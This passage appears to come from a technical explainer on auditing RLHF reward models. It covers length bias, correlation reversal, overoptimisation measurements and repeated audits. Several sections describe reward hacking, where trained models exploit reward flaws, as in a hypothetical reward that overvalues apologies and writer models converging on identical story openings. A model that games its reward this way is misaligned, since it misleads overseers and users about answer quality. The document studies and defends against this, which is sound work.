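| The reward ignores length | Gap of 0.04, explained by lost steps | Tested and not refuted |
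| Extra length has the same effect whether it is padding or explanation | None | Merely assumed |
| Annotators want what users want | None | Merely assumed |
| The results hold for the trained model's answers | None yet | Merely assumed |

The audit uses no instrument, so it doesn't need the exclusion restriction. The result is good by the standards of this field. The company has reason to believe that the reward doesn't depend on length and that annotators don't care much about length.

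### How training moves the answers

The last assumption in the table, overlap, is likely to fail once training starts. The company checked it only in its own data, but training reinforces whatever scores highest, including combinations of features that are rare in that data.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose the company's reward has the same flaw. One answer in 1,000 apologises and then says little, and the reward scores such answers 3 points above the rest. The data set contains 20,000 answers, so only about 20 are of this kind, and an audit of length would never notice them. With $\beta = 0.5$ in the formula for the best language model, training multiplies their odds by $e^{3/0.5} \approx 403$:

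$$\frac{1}{999} \times 403 \approx 0.40.$$

Apologies now make up 29 percent of answers. With $\beta = 0.3$ they would make up 96 percent.

Developers usually restrain training with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved, on average, from its starting point. This penalty gives little protection against a single bad habit. Raising the rate of apologies from 0.1 to 29 percent takes a divergence of only 1.4 nats (the usual unit). Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran training past 200 nats in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, a study of repeated training on human feedback.

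### When two good features stop going together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured what happens to a reward model's accuracy when a correlation in its training data reverses. They used UltraFeedback, a public data set that scores answers from 0 to 5 on several qualities, including truthfulness and following instructions. They defined the true reward as

$$r = \tfrac14(\text{truthfulness}) + \tfrac34(\text{instruction-following})$$

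and used it to decide which answer won each comparison. The reward models saw the winners but not the scores. Each of four training sets had 15,000 comparisons and a different correlation between the two answers' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following. One test set matched the training data. The other contained only pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which made the correlation −0.8.

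| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy where the correlation was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on similar data but by 6.7 points on the reversed pairs, so a developer who tested only on similar data would underestimate the loss. The reversed pairs are harder to begin with because the two qualities push the reward in opposite directions, leaving a smaller difference between the responses. The drop in accuracy on these pairs is therefore more informative than the accuracy itself.

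The reason is that most pairs in correlated data reveal little about how much each quality matters. If one answer is both more truthful and better at following instructions, it wins whatever the weights. Only the other pairs show which quality counts for more. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of such pairs is

$$\frac12 - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

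which is half of all pairs at $\rho = 0$ but only 14 percent at $\rho = 0.9$. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, which gives 28 percent. In the invented audit, 20 percent of pairs break the link between length and completeness, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.81.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the fall in accuracy as a statistical problem. Some informative pairs remain even at 0.9, so with unlimited data a reward model could still learn the weights.

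### Measurements of reward error during training

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with the classic result, from 2023, that the gap between a learned reward and the true one grows predictably as training pushes harder on the learned one. Part of the explanation is that a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so its errors depend on which answers it was fitted to. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put this formally. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters that best fit preferences over the starting model's answers, and $\theta^*$ those that best fit preferences over the answers after $i$ training steps. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the average loss on the later answers, then

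$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_i(\theta^*).$$

More comparisons between the starting model's answers bring the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$, so they can't close this gap. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions instead of text, the reward model's accuracy dropped quickly during training, while the true reward rose, then fell.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar result for short stories. A judge model with 4 billion parameters picked the better of two stories, and its choices were used to train a writer model of the same size. A separate reference model's rating of the writer peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, a drop of 300 points means the earlier version would win about 85 percent of comparisons with the later one.

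Accuracy on a fixed test didn't identify the best judge. One version agreed with the reference on 79.2 percent of test pairs and a later version on 82.3 percent, but training with the earlier one produced the better writer. The stories also became alike. With another judge, 94 percent of the writer's stories at its highest-rated point opened with the same line. The reference is a language model fitted to votes on Reddit stories, and may also misjudge stories unlike those it was fitted to. The decline was therefore measured only by one learned judge's standard, and human readers would be needed to show whether the stories really got worse.

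Rewards don't always deteriorate like this. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a large model estimated the probability that a small model's answer to a maths problem was correct, and that probability was the reward. The researchers also had the answer key, so they could measure the reward's error on all 25,600 of the small model's training answers. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers for all 100 training steps, and the small model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent.

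The same reward did worse on problems that the small model usually failed. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 percent were. The researchers had calibrated it on problems of mixed difficulty, so harder problems were enough to make it overconfident. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the reward, and 100 steps is a short run. Still, few studies check a reward so directly on the answers it is shaping. Without an answer key, a company would have to pay people to do the same check.

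### Repeating the audit

The company should therefore pause training at intervals and audit the new answers. It can first measure how far they have moved from the old ones by training a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier gets 2 percent wrong on an equal mix, the bound used for overlap implies that at most 20 percent of the answers are of a kind that both models plausibly write. Neubrander and colleagues suggest reporting the share of propensity scores inside a chosen range, and the company could report that share too. A poor result means that the old verdicts no longer cover most of the answers. It doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, because the classifier may be relying on a difference that readers don't care about, such as an opening line.

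The company then needs new ratings. When the reward scores one answer a point higher than another, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time. If they prefer it in only 58 percent of 1,000 such pairs, the reward has become overconfident, and the company should repeat the rewriting tests on the new answers to find out which features the reward now overvalues.

Reweighting the old comparisons takes less work. Ackermann and colleagues give more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to write, then refit the reward model. On a summarisation task, a reference model preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for standard training. But the weights may explain little of this gain. To keep the weights from varying too much, they raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a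 ratio of a million into 1.01. Letting the model drift further from its starting point, with the original reward, reached 67.5 percent. Reweighting also can't supply preferences about answers that nobody rated.

Wolf and colleagues studied the more expensive approach of collecting fresh comparisons between the latest model's answers and fitting a new reward model. Over four rounds, the learned reward came closer to the reference reward used to generate the labels. The best results came from keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting the language model from its original state each time, because a model that had already learned to exploit the reward was hard to repair. The gains shrank after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. The study used very small models and simulated labels, so a commercial chatbot may need a different number of rounds.

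### Collecting the missing comparisons and limiting the claim

New comparisons are more useful if they break the correlations in the old data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose generating pairs of answers that differ in a single factor. The company in the example could also look for pairs in which the longer answer is less complete. With completeness adjusted for, the standard error on the effect of length is 1.2 points. Another 2,000 ordinary pairs would reduce it to 1.1, while 2,000 of the rare pairs would reduce it to 0.9, a reduction that would take about 6,800 ordinary pairs. If a language model writes the new pairs, someone has to check them for unintended changes, or the company may break one correlation and introduce another.

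No collection will cover every answer that a model could learn to write, so the company should state where it trusts the reward. It could say that the reward showed no length bias on answers of 50 to 600 words to factual questions in English, written by the starting model, and that nobody has tested it on code, fiction or answers that open with an apology. The audit doesn't support the broader claim that the reward is free of length bias. The company can then count how many of the trained model's answers fall outside the tested range, and stop training when the count passes a limit it set in advance.
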